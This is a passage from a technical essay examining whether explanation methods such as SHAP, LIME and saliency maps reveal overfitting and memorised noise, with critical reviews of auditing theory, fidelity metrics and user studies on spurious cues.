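records, where c₀ and c₁ are fixed constants, then some model and some set of explanations will make the estimate wrong at least a third of the time. For small ε, this number is roughly proportional to 1/(ελ). The proof constructs models for which a handful of records from a region provide no information about which model is in use, so adding up many such handfuls achieves nothing.

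This is a worst case for the model and the explanations, but it applies to almost any data distribution with a continuous feature. The explanations can be as simple as boxes with a single label, like those that the anchor method produces.

Large regions do make auditing possible. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg describe an auditor who splits the records in two and uses one part to check the explanations in the other. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this takes about

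1/ε₂² + 1/(λ·γ²·ε₁²)

records, where ε₁ is the relative error in the threshold and ε₂ the error in the final estimate. If γ, ε₁ and ε₂ are all 0.1, the auditor needs about 10,000 records in each region to tell a disagreement rate of 10% from one of 9% or 11%. That means about 100,000 records in total if every region contains at least a tenth of all applicants, and about 10 billion if some region contains only one in a million.

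Adding features can force the regions to be small. In the example with three spheres, each extra feature cuts the upper limit on the share of inputs that a reasonably accurate linear explanation can cover to a third of its previous value. To expect one other record in the same region as a given record, an auditor would need at least 81 records when there are 5 features and about 20,000 when there are 10. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg believe that explanations of image classifiers cover similarly small regions in practice, but they report no measurements. They are more optimistic about anchors on tables with few features, because that method looks for rules with high coverage. Their framework does not include SHAP, which specifies no region, and they stress that an explanation could pass the audit and still mislead people in some other way.

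They conclude that groups of users can never audit explanations in complex, high-dimensional settings, and that auditing there requires a third party with more access to the model. A later result suggests that access to the model may not be enough. In *Learning Conditional Averages*, Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues (2026) study how many labelled examples are needed to estimate the average label in the neighbourhood of each input. For an anchor, that average gives the rule's precision, so their results apply directly to auditing anchors.

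In their analysis, the difficulty depends on the largest number of inputs that can be chosen so that none lies in another's neighbourhood. If all inputs share one neighbourhood, that number is 1, and a modest sample is enough however complicated the model is. If there are 100 separate neighbourhoods, it is 100. If it is infinite and each of those inputs has a neighbour with the opposite label, no sample size is enough for every distribution of inputs, even if the auditor knows the model completely. The precision of "applicants from Mill Lane are refused" depends on who applies from Mill Lane. The model does not contain that information, so an auditor with full access to it would still need plenty of data about applicants.

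### How much other data does each explanation cover?

The theorem about test error and the auditing result turn out to depend on much the same quantity. In the simplified case, ρ is 1/√λ and R is roughly proportional to 1/√m, so the complexity term is proportional (up to a logarithm) to

ρ·R ≈ 1/√(λm).

The product λm is the expected number of training inputs in each neighbourhood. The auditor similarly needs λn, the expected number of records in the smallest region, to be large. In both cases, even a thousand accurate explanations provide no evidence about other inputs if each explanation's region contains no other data points.

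Many accurate explanations are therefore evidence of regular behaviour only if each one holds over a region that contains data besides the point being explained. In the interval example, each region contained one training borrower, so the 100 explanations only listed the memorised labels. If each explanation had to match the model's outputs for 50 of the 100 borrowers, a constant could not have fitted the coin tosses, so either the explanation error or the training error would have been high.

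Günther and colleagues suggest that developers report explanations for a region around an input instead of for the input alone. These would show whether the model behaves steadily near that input. To show that this steadiness matters for other people, developers would also have to report how many held-out inputs fall in the region and how closely the explanations match the model on them.

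## Do fidelity scores fall when a model has learned noise?

A fidelity score compares an explanation with the model's own outputs, and correct labels usually play no part in the calculation. One common score for image explanations, μ-fidelity, works by blanking out random sets of pixels. For each set S, it records how far the model's output drops and compares the drop with the total score that the explanation φ gave to those pixels:

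μF = correlation between Σφᵢ (summed over S) and f(x) − f(x with S blanked).

An explanation of a linear model can get a perfect fidelity score even if the model has learned noise. Setting feature i to zero removes exactly wᵢxᵢ from the output, so an explanation that multiplies each feature by its weight has a μ-fidelity of 1. This is true for both the model that memorised 100 coin tosses and a linear model that has learned a real trend.

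In a non-linear model, learning noise can lower a fidelity score by changing the model's shape. The memorised label in the spike model cuts R² from 1 to 0.00 for a line fitted between 0.46 and 0.56. A line fitted between 0.50 and 0.52 still gets 0.99, because it can follow the side of the spike. So whether the score falls depends on how well the explanation method can follow the noise, and experiments are needed to find out what happens with real networks.

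### Five networks, each missing a fifth of the images

Fel and colleagues tested this with image classifiers trained on 50 classes of ImageNet photographs, small pictures from CIFAR10, satellite images from EuroSAT, and greyscale pictures of clothes from Fashion-MNIST. They split each dataset into five parts and trained five networks, each with a different part left out, so every image was in the training data of four networks but not the fifth.

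They explained the networks' predictions with seven methods that score the regions of an image:

- the plain gradient;
- the gradient multiplied by the input;
- integrated gradients, which adds up slopes along a path from a blank image;
- SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies;
- Grad-CAM, which uses the activity of the network's last convolutional layer;
- Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM;
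- RISE, which runs the network on thousands of randomly masked copies.

They then damaged the networks, either by training them on data in which 5%, 10% or 30% of the labels were wrong, or by adding random noise to 5%, 10% or 30% of a trained network.

To measure how general an explanation is, they compare the explanation from the network that never saw an image with the explanations from the four that did. The distance between two explanations is

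δ = 1 − |ρ|,

where ρ is the rank correlation between their pixel scores. The generalizability score, MeGe, uses only pairs of networks that both classify the image correctly:

MeGe = 1 / (1 + average δ).

If leaving an image out of training never changes its explanation, MeGe is 1. If the average distance is 0.25, MeGe is 0.8.

The consistency score, ReCo, also uses pairs in which exactly one network is correct. Two networks that disagree about an image should have different explanations for it, so the distances for these pairs should be larger. ReCo measures how well a distance threshold separates the two groups. The value for a given threshold is the share of distances up to it that come from pairs where both networks are right, plus the share of distances above it that come from pairs where one is wrong, minus 1. ReCo is the highest value over all thresholds.

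Suppose the distances are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 when both networks are right, and 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 when one is wrong. With a threshold of 0.3, all three distances at or below the threshold belong to the first group, and four of the five above it belong to the second. ReCo is 1 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.8, which is the highest value any threshold gives for these distances, whereas a clean separation would give 1.

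MeGe and ReCo fell for all seven methods as the damage to the networks increased, but fidelity did not. On ImageNet, Fel and colleagues averaged μ-fidelity over 10,000 test images and found that it stayed roughly level even for badly damaged networks. They take this as evidence that a faithful explanation may reflect strategies that are not general.

MeGe and ReCo scores also differ between methods with similar fidelity scores. On undamaged ImageNet networks, Grad-CAM and RISE had almost the same μ-fidelity (0.69 and 0.67), but RISE scored higher on both MeGe (0.66 versus 0.34) and ReCo (0.59 versus 0.35).

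### How much of this is about memorisation?

The fidelity result is convincing, but only part of the experiment concerns learned noise. Adding random numbers to a trained network's weights damages it without making it fit its training data any better. Training on wrong labels is closer to learning noise, but Fel and colleagues do not report how accurately those networks reproduced the wrong labels, so it is unclear how much the networks memorised. When 10% of the labels are wrong, a network can still learn few of the wrong ones.

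MeGe leaves out most of the memorised images. Suppose a picture of a horse has the label "ship". The four networks that trained on it may have memorised "ship", while the fifth will probably answer "horse". When the fifth network is paired with one of the others, only one of the two is right, whichever label counts as correct, so the picture contributes to ReCo and not to MeGe. The fall in MeGe must come mainly from other images, whose explanations became less stable when the training labels got worse.

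The absolute values of the published scores are also hard to interpret, although comparisons between them may still be sound. A distance of 1 − |ρ| lies between 0 and 1, so MeGe should never be below 0.5, but several reported scores are, including the 0.34 for Grad-CAM. The calculation must have differed from the description. Fel adds that MeGe is artificially high for integrated gradients and for the gradient multiplied by the input. Both methods multiply by the image, which is the same for every network and makes the explanations look alike.

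### Retrained models as a stand-in for other inputs

General behaviour concerns one model on many images, but MeGe compares several models' explanations of the same image. Fel and colleagues chose this to avoid two problems with comparing explanations of different images. Two photographs of pandas can have very different heatmaps just because the pandas are in different places, and two similar heatmaps can rest on different visual features.

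This is a reasonable choice, but MeGe can mislead about whether an explanation for one input holds for others. The linear model that memorised coin tosses has one explanation that holds for every borrower. Retrained on a different four-fifths of the borrowers, it would learn substantially different weights, so its MeGe score would be poor. By contrast, several networks could all learn the curved boundary between two interlocking crescents. Their explanations at any given point would agree, so MeGe would be high, although the correct explanation changes along the boundary.

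Retraining also changes more than one image. Any two of the five networks share only three-quarters of their training data, and in practice each training run involves its own random choices. Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert (2025), in *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, study how to measure the sensitivity of explanations to this randomness and find no single metric that measures it fully.

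Randomness seems to matter most for networks that memorise. Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Neural Network Memorization Dissection*, compared what networks had learned from true and random labels, and summed up the result as one way to learn and N ways to memorise. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 small convolutional networks from different random starting points on CIFAR10 with the true labels, and another 20 on a single fixed set of random labels. The networks trained on true labels largely agreed on both training and test images. Those trained on random labels ended up agreeing almost perfectly on the training images, but on test images they grew more confident and disagreed more as training went on. Across starting points, their predicted labels for a test image were spread evenly over the ten classes.

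An explanation of one such network's prediction for a new image may therefore be faithful even if nine out of ten networks that memorised the training data equally well would predict something else. Attri and Guth did not compute explanations, but their result suggests that some of the fall in MeGe could have occurred even if Fel and colleagues had retrained every network on identical data. Researchers could measure how much by training several networks on the same images and wrong labels, changing only the starting point.

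Different architectures may learn different but valid reasons for the same answer, so agreement across models is a limited guide to the quality of an explanation, according to a catalogue of explanation metrics from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence. This concern applies less to Fel and colleagues' comparisons of damaged networks, because they kept the architecture fixed within each one.

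### Networks with limited slopes

Fel and colleagues also looked for networks whose explanations score better. They tried 1-Lipschitz networks, which satisfy

|f(x) − f(z)| ≤ |x − z|

for every pair of inputs, so that the output can never change faster than the input. On CIFAR10, these networks were about as accurate as the standard ones (78%, give or take 4 points).

| Method | MeGe, standard → 1-Lipschitz | ReCo, standard → 1-Lipschitz |
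|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.45 → 0.58 | 0.15 → 0.81 |
| Gradient × input | 0.55 → 0.67 | 0.09 → 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.58 → 0.72 | 0.11 → 0.60 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.46 → 0.60 | 0.15 → 0.90 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.72 → 0.75 | 0.64 → 0.67 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.83 → 0.54 | 0.49 → 0.24 |
| RISE | 0.57 → 0.85 | 0.52 → 0.84 |

Both scores rose for six of the seven methods, in some cases by a large amount. The exception was Grad-CAM++, which had the highest MeGe of any method on the standard network and the lowest on the 1-Lipschitz one. Scores for Grad-CAM, a closely related method, barely changed.

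A limit on the slope is not enough to apply the theorems in which a gradient is more informative about smooth functions, because those theorems also need a limit on how fast the slope changes. For a classifier, a limit on the slope alone rules out very little. Dividing all of a network's outputs by 1,000 divides every slope by 1,000 without changing the predicted classes or the ranking of the pixels. A network that has memorised its labels can therefore be rescaled until it is 1-Lipschitz, and its gradient explanations will rank the pixels as before. Any benefit from the constraint must come from how it affects training. The architecture could also explain the difference, because the 1-Lipschitz network had only three convolutional layers and the standard one was a much deeper ResNet-18. Fel and colleagues did not train the small architecture without the constraint, so their comparison cannot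 separate the two explanations.

### The random-label test

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) shuffled all the training labels of standard image datasets and trained networks until they reproduced more than 95% of the shuffled labels. On test images, the networks did no better than guessing. The researchers then generated explanations for these networks and for networks trained on the true labels, using the same test images.

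The gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and the Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. Some other maps still looked sensible. Guided backpropagation is a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network. For a handwritten zero, it gave positive scores to most of the digit, even though the network had learned nothing about digits. Integrated gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input often reversed the sign of their scores, but the outline of the digit remained clear. Adebayo and colleagues thought an analyst could easily mistake such maps for legitimate explanations.

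A memorising network could have a plausible map for two reasons. The map may be unfaithful, in which case it would look much the same for any network. Or it may correctly show which pixels this network uses to recall arbitrary labels.

The first diagnosis fits guided backpropagation. In a separate test, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and the method's maps hardly changed. The maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no model.

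The second diagnosis is at least possible for the gradient multiplied by the input. The background pixels in an image of a handwritten digit have a value of zero, so they all get a score of zero. That score is correct if it is meant to measure the effect of making those pixels black, since they already are. A network that memorises labels for these images also has to tell them apart, and they differ only in their strokes, so a faithful map of the network should highlight the strokes.

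*The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022) gives another reason to take this seriously. It trained networks on random labels while randomly altering the images during training, and found that all but the last layers learned useful features and did not fit the random labels. A map that highlights meaningful parts of an image could be an accurate account of those layers. (This depended on the random alterations, so it may not carry over to the networks that Adebayo and colleagues trained.)

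Blanking out the highlighted pixels helps to show whether the map is unfaithful or the model has memorised its training data. If the output barely changes, the map is probably unfaithful. If the output drops sharply and test accuracy is at chance, the map is probably faithful and the model has probably memorised. A fidelity score is useful here because it doesn't depend on how good the model is.

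The random-weights test is not decisive, because a method can fail it as a result of how the architecture and the task interact, as Chaszczewicz (2023) points out in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*. The structure of a network may be enough to produce sensible-looking maps on some images, while the same method may depend strongly on the weights in other cases. The random-label test provides no direct evidence about explanations of memorised predictions, because Adebayo and colleagues explained test images and the memorised labels belong to the training images.

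### Malnutrition in Madagascar

A recent study does report that fidelity scores stop working on overfitted models. Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, predicted which of four levels of chronic malnutrition applied in regions of Madagascar. They had 253 records with 83 features each, and trained on 208 of them. They explained a random forest, a neural network and XGBoost (a method that adds up many small decision trees) with SHAP and LIME. To score an explanation, they replaced its top k features with average values and calculated

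F_k = 1 − |f(x) − f(x with the top k replaced)| / (|f(x)| + ε),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

| Model and explainer | 3 features replaced | 10 replaced | 82 replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, SHAP | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.620 |
| XGBoost, LIME | 0.622 | 0.621 | 0.620 |
| Random forest, SHAP | 0.858 | 0.792 | 0.757 |
| Neural network, SHAP | 0.839 | 0.734 | 0.735 |
| Neural network, LIME | 0.984 | 0.957 | 0.734 |
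| Regularised XGBoost, SHAP | 0.715 | 0.713 | 0.712 |
| Regularised neural network, LIME | 0.977 | 0.942 | 0.802 |

Ralinirina and colleagues conclude from the flat XGBoost rows that fidelity no longer separates good explanations from bad ones when a model is overfitted. The evidence for this is weak for several reasons.

By the paper's own formula, a fidelity score near 1 means that removing the top features hardly changed the prediction, but the paper interprets it as a noticeable change. If an output of 0.9 stays at 0.9, the score is 1, and if it falls to 0.45, the score is 0.5. For the neural network, the paper takes LIME's score of 0.984 as a sign that its top three features are important, although replacing them changed the output by only about 1.6%. Replacing SHAP's top three changed it by about 16%. The error also affects the paper's overall "Trust Score", which averages fidelity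 with a measure of stability and ranks LIME above SHAP on this network (0.812 to 0.729). Reversing the fidelity score puts SHAP ahead, by about 0.47 to 0.43.

Replacing three features moved XGBoost's output by 38% on average, and replacing 82 of the 83 moved it no further. These flat rows could mean that SHAP and LIME both found the few features that matter. Ralinirina and colleagues prefer another explanation, which is that the model is so confident that removing any features shifts its output by a similar amount. Replacing three features that SHAP and LIME rated unimportant would have distinguished the two explanations, but the researchers did not try this.

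They also report that SHAP gave every feature a score of zero for some XGBoost predictions, which they attribute to the model's near-certainty. SHAP scores can all be zero only if the prediction equals the average prediction. One level of malnutrition had just three records. A model that gives almost every record a probability near zero for that level would produce all-zero scores without overfitting.

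It is doubtful that the models were overfitted. An overfitted model does markedly worse on new data, but XGBoost had an AUC of 0.992 on the test records and 0.999 in cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out a different part of the data. Ralinirina and colleagues say that the classes may be easy to separate. The scores could be too high, though this has not been shown. Only three of the five cross-validation rounds were usable. The records also cover 23 regions over many years, so a random split can put the same region in both training and test data, and a model that merely recognises regions might do well on both.

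Regularisation, which limits a model's complexity, did not have the clear effect the paper describes either. XGBoost's fidelity scores remained almost flat. For the neural network with LIME, the gap in scores between replacing 3 and 82 features narrowed from 0.25 to 0.175, although the paper says that regularisation made the pattern stronger. The original random forest and neural network had test AUCs of 0.999, higher than XGBoost's, and their fidelity scores were never flat. The flat scores therefore look specific to XGBoost on these data.

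### What makes the scores move

In one study of language models, a faithfulness score did follow accuracy. *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (2024) masked the words that an explanation highlighted and counted how often the model's label changed. Before fine-tuning, the label changed in fewer than 5% of cases for some combinations of model and dataset. The rate tended to rise as fine-tuning improved accuracy, most clearly where the model had started out badly. The untuned models scored low mainly because they gave nearly every input the same label, so masking would have made no difference whichever words the explanation highlighted. A memorising model, by contrast, gives varied and confident answers that masking can easily change.

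*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, reports that the results of masking tests depend on how large the masked pieces are, what replaces them, and whether the score follows the model's confidence in its predicted class or in the correct class. The last choice matters for a model that has learned noise, because a score that follows the correct class depends on the image's label. Correcting the label of a mislabelled training image can then change its fidelity score, even though the model and the explanation stay the same.

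*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) compared explanations across many models that perform about equally well on the same task. Its faithfulness score is a rank correlation, so random explanations would score about 0. SHAP averaged 0.63 on California house prices and 0.29 on wine quality, and LIME showed a similar gap. SHAP's scores varied much less among models trained on the same dataset, from 0.58 to 0.66 for house prices and from 0.20 to 0.35 for wine quality. Noise in the wine ratings might have lowered the faithfulness scores on that dataset, but the two datasets differ in many other ways. Shuffling some of the house prices and retraining would test the effect of noise more directly.

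Some explanation-based measures do respond to overfitting. *Generalizability vs. Counterfactual Explainability Trade-Off* (2025) proposes a measure of how easily a small change to an input flips its label, and reports that the average rises as a model overfits. The interval model that memorised 100 coin tosses shows why. If an input moves by a random distance of up to 0.01 in either direction, it lands in a neighbouring interval half the time. Half of those intervals have the other label, so the label flips about 25% of the time, compared with about 0.5% for a model with a single cut-off. The measure doesn't require correct labels, but it detects nearby boundaries whether or not memorisation caused them, so the error-free classifier for three concentric spheres would also score badly if the spheres were close together.

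An explanation's content can change even when its fidelity does not. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) added pure noise features to several datasets, retrained the models, and measured what share of the total SHAP score went to the original features. On inputs where the models were confident, most of the score went to the original features. On inputs where the models were uncertain because they lacked relevant training data, much more of it went to the noise. The study treats this as a fault in the explanations, but they would be correct if the models were using the noise features.

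## Is an explanation useless if it reports the noise a model relies on?

The best reply to the argument about overfitted models is that an explanation can expose a model's reliance on noise by reporting it, whereas a smoother, more sensible-looking explanation would hide the fault. If a lender's model rejects an applicant for being 43 and living in Mill Lane, a faithful explanation lists the age and the street. A loan officer who reads it learns almost nothing about how the model treats other applicants, but may well conclude that the model has learned something absurd.

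The reply is right that refuting a claim is easier than establishing one. A single explanation can show that a model does not always use sensible features, although it cannot show that the model generally does. The refutation requires no assumption about how smooth the model is or how typical the applicant is, but the reader must know from another source that the street is irrelevant.

### Features the model uses and features that help

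Molnar and colleagues simulated 20 features and a target, all independent of one another, so every feature was noise and the best possible model would always predict the target's average. They then fitted XGBoost with its default settings to a small training set, and the model overfitted.

SHAP importance, which averages the size of a feature's SHAP scores over many predictions, revealed all the features that the model used, but permutation importance on test data showed none of them to be relevant.

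1. Measure the model's error on held-out examples.
2. Shuffle one feature's values among those examples and leave everything else alone.
3. Run the model again and measure the new error.
4. The increase in error is the feature's importance.

We can work out why the answer is zero here. If the target Y is unrelated to the features and the model's predictions are right on average, the mean squared error on new data is

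Var(Y) + Var(f(X)).

Shuffling an independent feature changes individual predictions but not the variance of the predictions or the target, so the expected error stays the same. For example, a target spread evenly between 0 and 1 has a variance of about 0.083. If the model's predictions have a variance of 0.030, its error is 0.113 before and after shuffling. Always predicting the average would give an error of 0.083, so the model would do better without the features. A permutation importance of zero therefore does not mean that the model ignores a feature, or even that using the feature does no harm.

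Both methods are correct. SHAP shows which features move the model's outputs, and permutation importance shows which features make those outputs more accurate on new data. If a feature scores high on SHAP but zero on permutation importance, the model uses it without any benefit, which is good evidence that the model has learned noise.

However, the permutation test needs held-out labels, and anyone who has those can detect the overfitting from the test error alone. SHAP adds a list of the features involved. Without the labels, SHAP would give no cause for suspicion. If the 20 columns had names like "income" and "age", each explanation would look ordinary.

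### A passenger number on the Titanic

In *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees*, Loecher (2020) trained a random forest to predict who survived the sinking of the Titanic from each passenger's age, sex, ticket class and passenger number. The passenger number has no bearing on survival, but SHAP still gave it some importance, whereas permutation importance did not.

Trees pick up such features because a number with many values offers many places to split. Suppose four passengers are left at one point in a tree and one of them died. A cut on passenger number isolates that person if their number is the highest or lowest of the four, which happens by chance half the time. A meaningless yes/no feature, with both values equally likely, isolates them only one time in eight.

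The problem is worst in deep trees, which make many splits among few examples. Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests*, prove a result about an older measure, mean decrease in impurity, which adds up how much each feature's splits improve the fit to the training data. Under mild conditions, the expected total importance of all irrelevant features is at most

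C·d·log(np)/m,

where n is the number of training examples, p the number of features, d the maximum depth, m the minimum number of examples in a leaf, and C a constant. If no feature is relevant and the trees fit every training label exactly, the irrelevant features get credit for all the variation in those labels. The theorem does not cover SHAP, but Loecher points out that both measures build on the changes in a tree's prediction from one split to the next.

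Loecher considers the passenger number's score a bias, and a violation of SHAP's "missingness" property. This seems too strong to us. The property requires a score of zero for features missing from the input. This forest does use the passenger number, so a score of zero would misdescribe it.

### Why leaving data out was not enough

In a random forest, each tree trains on a random draw of the examples that leaves out roughly a third of them. Loecher tried to fix the problem by computing each tree's SHAP scores only for the passengers it left out, but the passenger number kept its importance.

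A tree that splits on passenger number does so for every passenger, including those who weren't in the training data. The split still moves the predictions for these new passengers up or down, and SHAP importance measures the size of that movement whether or not it brings the prediction closer to the truth.

What did work was to multiply each left-out passenger's score φᵢ by the outcome yᵢ (1 for survivors, 0 for the dead) before averaging:

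(1/n)·Σ yᵢ·φᵢ.

Suppose half of the passengers survived and the passenger number moves every prediction up or down by 0.1. Among the passengers used to grow the tree, it raises the prediction for every survivor and lowers it for everyone else. Among the passengers left out, the direction is unrelated to survival.

| Passengers | Average size of the score | Average of score × outcome |
|---|---|---|
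| Used to grow the tree | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Left out | 0.1 | 0 |

Leaving data out does not change the first measure, but it removes the spurious importance from the second. Like permutation importance, the corrected score measures whether a feature helps, so it also needs the true outcomes.

Loecher found the same bias towards features with many values in simulations with 120 records and five features. Even when only a yes/no feature affected the outcome, SHAP strongly favoured a continuous feature and those with many categories. A larger simulation had 1,000 records and 50 features, five of them relevant. The relevant features had between 2 and 11 possible values, while the irrelevant ones had up to 51. The AUC in the table is the chance that a randomly chosen relevant feature gets a higher importance than a randomly chosen irrelevant one.

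| Importance measure | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mean decrease in impurity | 0.10 |
| SHAP, data used to grow the trees | 0.56 |
| Permutation importance | 0.65 |
| SHAP, all data | 0.66 |
| SHAP, data left out | 0.73 |
| Best corrected impurity measure | 0.92 |

Leaving data out raised SHAP's score from barely better than guessing to 0.73, but an irrelevant feature still outranked a relevant one in about a quarter of comparisons. The best measure penalises splits where the average outcome differs between the data used and the data left out.

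### Should explanations use training data or held-out data?

Some recent studies compute SHAP scores only on data the model was not trained on. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, set aside part of their data for explanations, on the grounds that SHAP scores on training data would exaggerate features the model has memorised. *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026), an economic forecasting study, trains a random forest on the data available at each date, explains only its next forecast, and averages the scores over all dates.

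Explaining held-out inputs is a sensible way to find out how a model usually behaves, but someone looking for memorised noise may want to explain training inputs as well. In the spike model, the memorised label distorts the slope for only about 8% of inputs, so most held-out explanations would show nothing unusual. Comparing the two sets of explanations should reveal more than either set alone.

Even an explanation of the memorised example itself can miss the problem. At x = 0.5, the exact top of the spike, the slope is

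f′(0.5) = 2,

which is the slope of the underlying trend. A gradient explanation of the mislabelled example therefore looks entirely normal. SHAP does better, because it compares the output of 1.6 with the average of about 1.015 and gives x a score of about 0.58, when a model that had learned only the trend would give it zero. But it assigns that score to x, which is a perfectly legitimate feature. A reader would have to know that the score should have been zero.

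This seems to us the main weakness of the reply. Passenger numbers and street names make good examples because they look irrelevant. An overfitted model can just as easily fit noise through income or age, and then a reader would recognise nothing in the explanation as wrong.

### Looking for fragile scores

Two methods from 2026 look for suspicious scores without requiring anyone to know which features are irrelevant. Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, replace each score with a range. A leaf with N training examples, n of them positive, normally outputs n/N. If we add m imaginary examples with unknown labels, the output could be anywhere from

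n/(N + m) to (n + m)/(N + m).

The method distributes a small number of imaginary examples among the leaves to make the range of the SHAP score as wide as possible. With two imaginary examples, a leaf that contains a single positive example could output anything from 0.33 to 1, while a leaf with 100 positive examples could output only 0.98 to 1. Scores that depend on a few training examples therefore tend to get wide ranges, which is useful for detecting memorisation.

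To check the ranges, Zhu and colleagues retrained their models on 100 random resamples of the training data. For random forests, features with wider ranges also tended to have scores that varied more between retrained models (rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.92). The correlations for single trees were much weaker, at 0.36 to 0.57.

But the ranges did little to separate noise from signal. In a version of Loecher's 50-feature simulation with 2,000 records, plain SHAP had an AUC of 0.82, the cautious end of the range 0.83, and a method using left-out data 0.85. Each figure averages only five repetitions, so we put little weight on the 0.01 difference between plain SHAP and the cautious end of the range. Zhu and colleagues say that the cautious end does not directly test whether an attribution carries over to unseen data.

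Caraker and colleagues retrain the model many times and measure how much the SHAP scores disagree. Their Feature Stability Index divides the typical variation in a feature's scores across models by the feature's average importance. Averaging the scores over the models made feature rankings far more reproducible. On a breast cancer dataset, the average rank correlation between repeated runs was 0.925 with averaging, compared with 0.376 for the usual single-model procedure.

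However, they target a different problem. When several features carry nearly the same information, such as a tumour's radius, perimeter and area, XGBoost may rely mostly on whichever it happens to pick first. A high index could therefore mean that a feature is redundant rather than noise. A low index doesn't rule out noise either. On real datasets, they retrained with different random seeds on the same training data, so a chance pattern that every model learns from those data would look stable. Averaging the scores also removes the peculiarities of the one model that a lender uses.

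### When do people notice a bad cue?

The paper that introduced LIME describes some successes. In one experiment, researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course, first without explanations and then with them.

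| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

There was no comparison group that only looked at the predictions twice, so a second look may account for part of the change, though the effect is large.

In another experiment, a text classifier separated posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers. On a new collection of websites about the two subjects, its accuracy was 57.3%. A second version, trained without many of the suspect words, was less accurate on the held-out posts (88.6%) but more accurate on the websites (69.0%). Crowd workers who compared explanations of the two classifiers were generally good at picking the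 second, while held-out accuracy favoured the first. The explanations revealed a fault that held-out accuracy did not reveal, because the held-out posts had the same headers.

In both experiments, people saw several explanations and could easily recognise the cue as irrelevant. The LIME paper also tested simulated users, who had to choose between two random forests after the researchers had added ten spurious features to the data. The simulated users did well, but the researchers had programmed them to distrust those ten features.

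Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked what happens when people do not know which spurious cue to look for. They trained image classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, after adding a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to one class. They then added the cue to images that a model had assigned to other classes, and counted the model as relying on the cue if more than 85% of those predictions switched to the class associated with it.

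They then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants received a warning about possible spurious cues. The explanations were SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV scores (which measure how much a prediction depends on a concept named in advance) or the most influential training images. The table gives the median ratings.

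| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Bad model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Bad model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method led unwarned participants to reject the bad model conclusively, and that only TCAV led warned participants to do so. Still, unwarned participants who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the bad model one point below the normal one, so the explanations may have raised some doubt. But their median rating of the bad model was 3, the middle of the scale, and a cautious hospital would want a clearer rejection.

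A heatmap can highlight a hospital tag only if the image contains one, and it can also falsely suggest that a model relies on the tag. When Adebayo and colleagues added tags to images and explained the predictions of normal models, which did not rely on the tags, the heatmaps still moderately resembled an ideal map that highlights only the tag. None of the heatmap methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

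### Is the information there but hard to see?

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations often contain evidence, invisible to people, that a model relies on a bad cue. They trained 100 image classifiers that relied on an artificial cue and 100 that did not. They then trained another classifier to tell from a single explanation which kind of model it came from, and tested it on models not used in its training. With heatmaps, it was right 80% of the time when the cue was a small square, 83% when it was a stripe and 72% when it was noise added to every pixel, compared with 50% for guessing. It was often right even when the image did not contain the cue.

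This is good evidence that the explanations contain usable information. However, the researchers trained the classifier on explanations they had already labelled as coming from good or bad models, with the same cue each time. These labelled examples supplied prior knowledge of the fault, and an engineer with one suspicious model has no such examples.

Making a model's explanations look right does not necessarily make the model rely on the right features. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, placed pictures of clothes on photographic backgrounds and added shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a background that usually matched the class, or a colour cast over the whole image. They measured reliance on a shortcut directly, as

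accuracy on images with only the clothes − accuracy on images with only the shortcut.

A negative value means that the model predicts better from the shortcut alone than from the clothes alone. Ordinary training on the coloured squares produced negative values at every shortcut strength tested. Explanations of these models could be highly faithful because they pointed to the square, as the reply to the argument implies.

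The researchers then trained models with a penalty for explanations that highlighted anything outside the clothes, or a reward for explanations that matched the clothes' outline. The share of importance falling on the clothes rose by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy on images with randomly assigned shortcuts rose by at most 1.6 points on average. Training on pictures of the clothes alone raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points, although the appearance of the explanations improved less.

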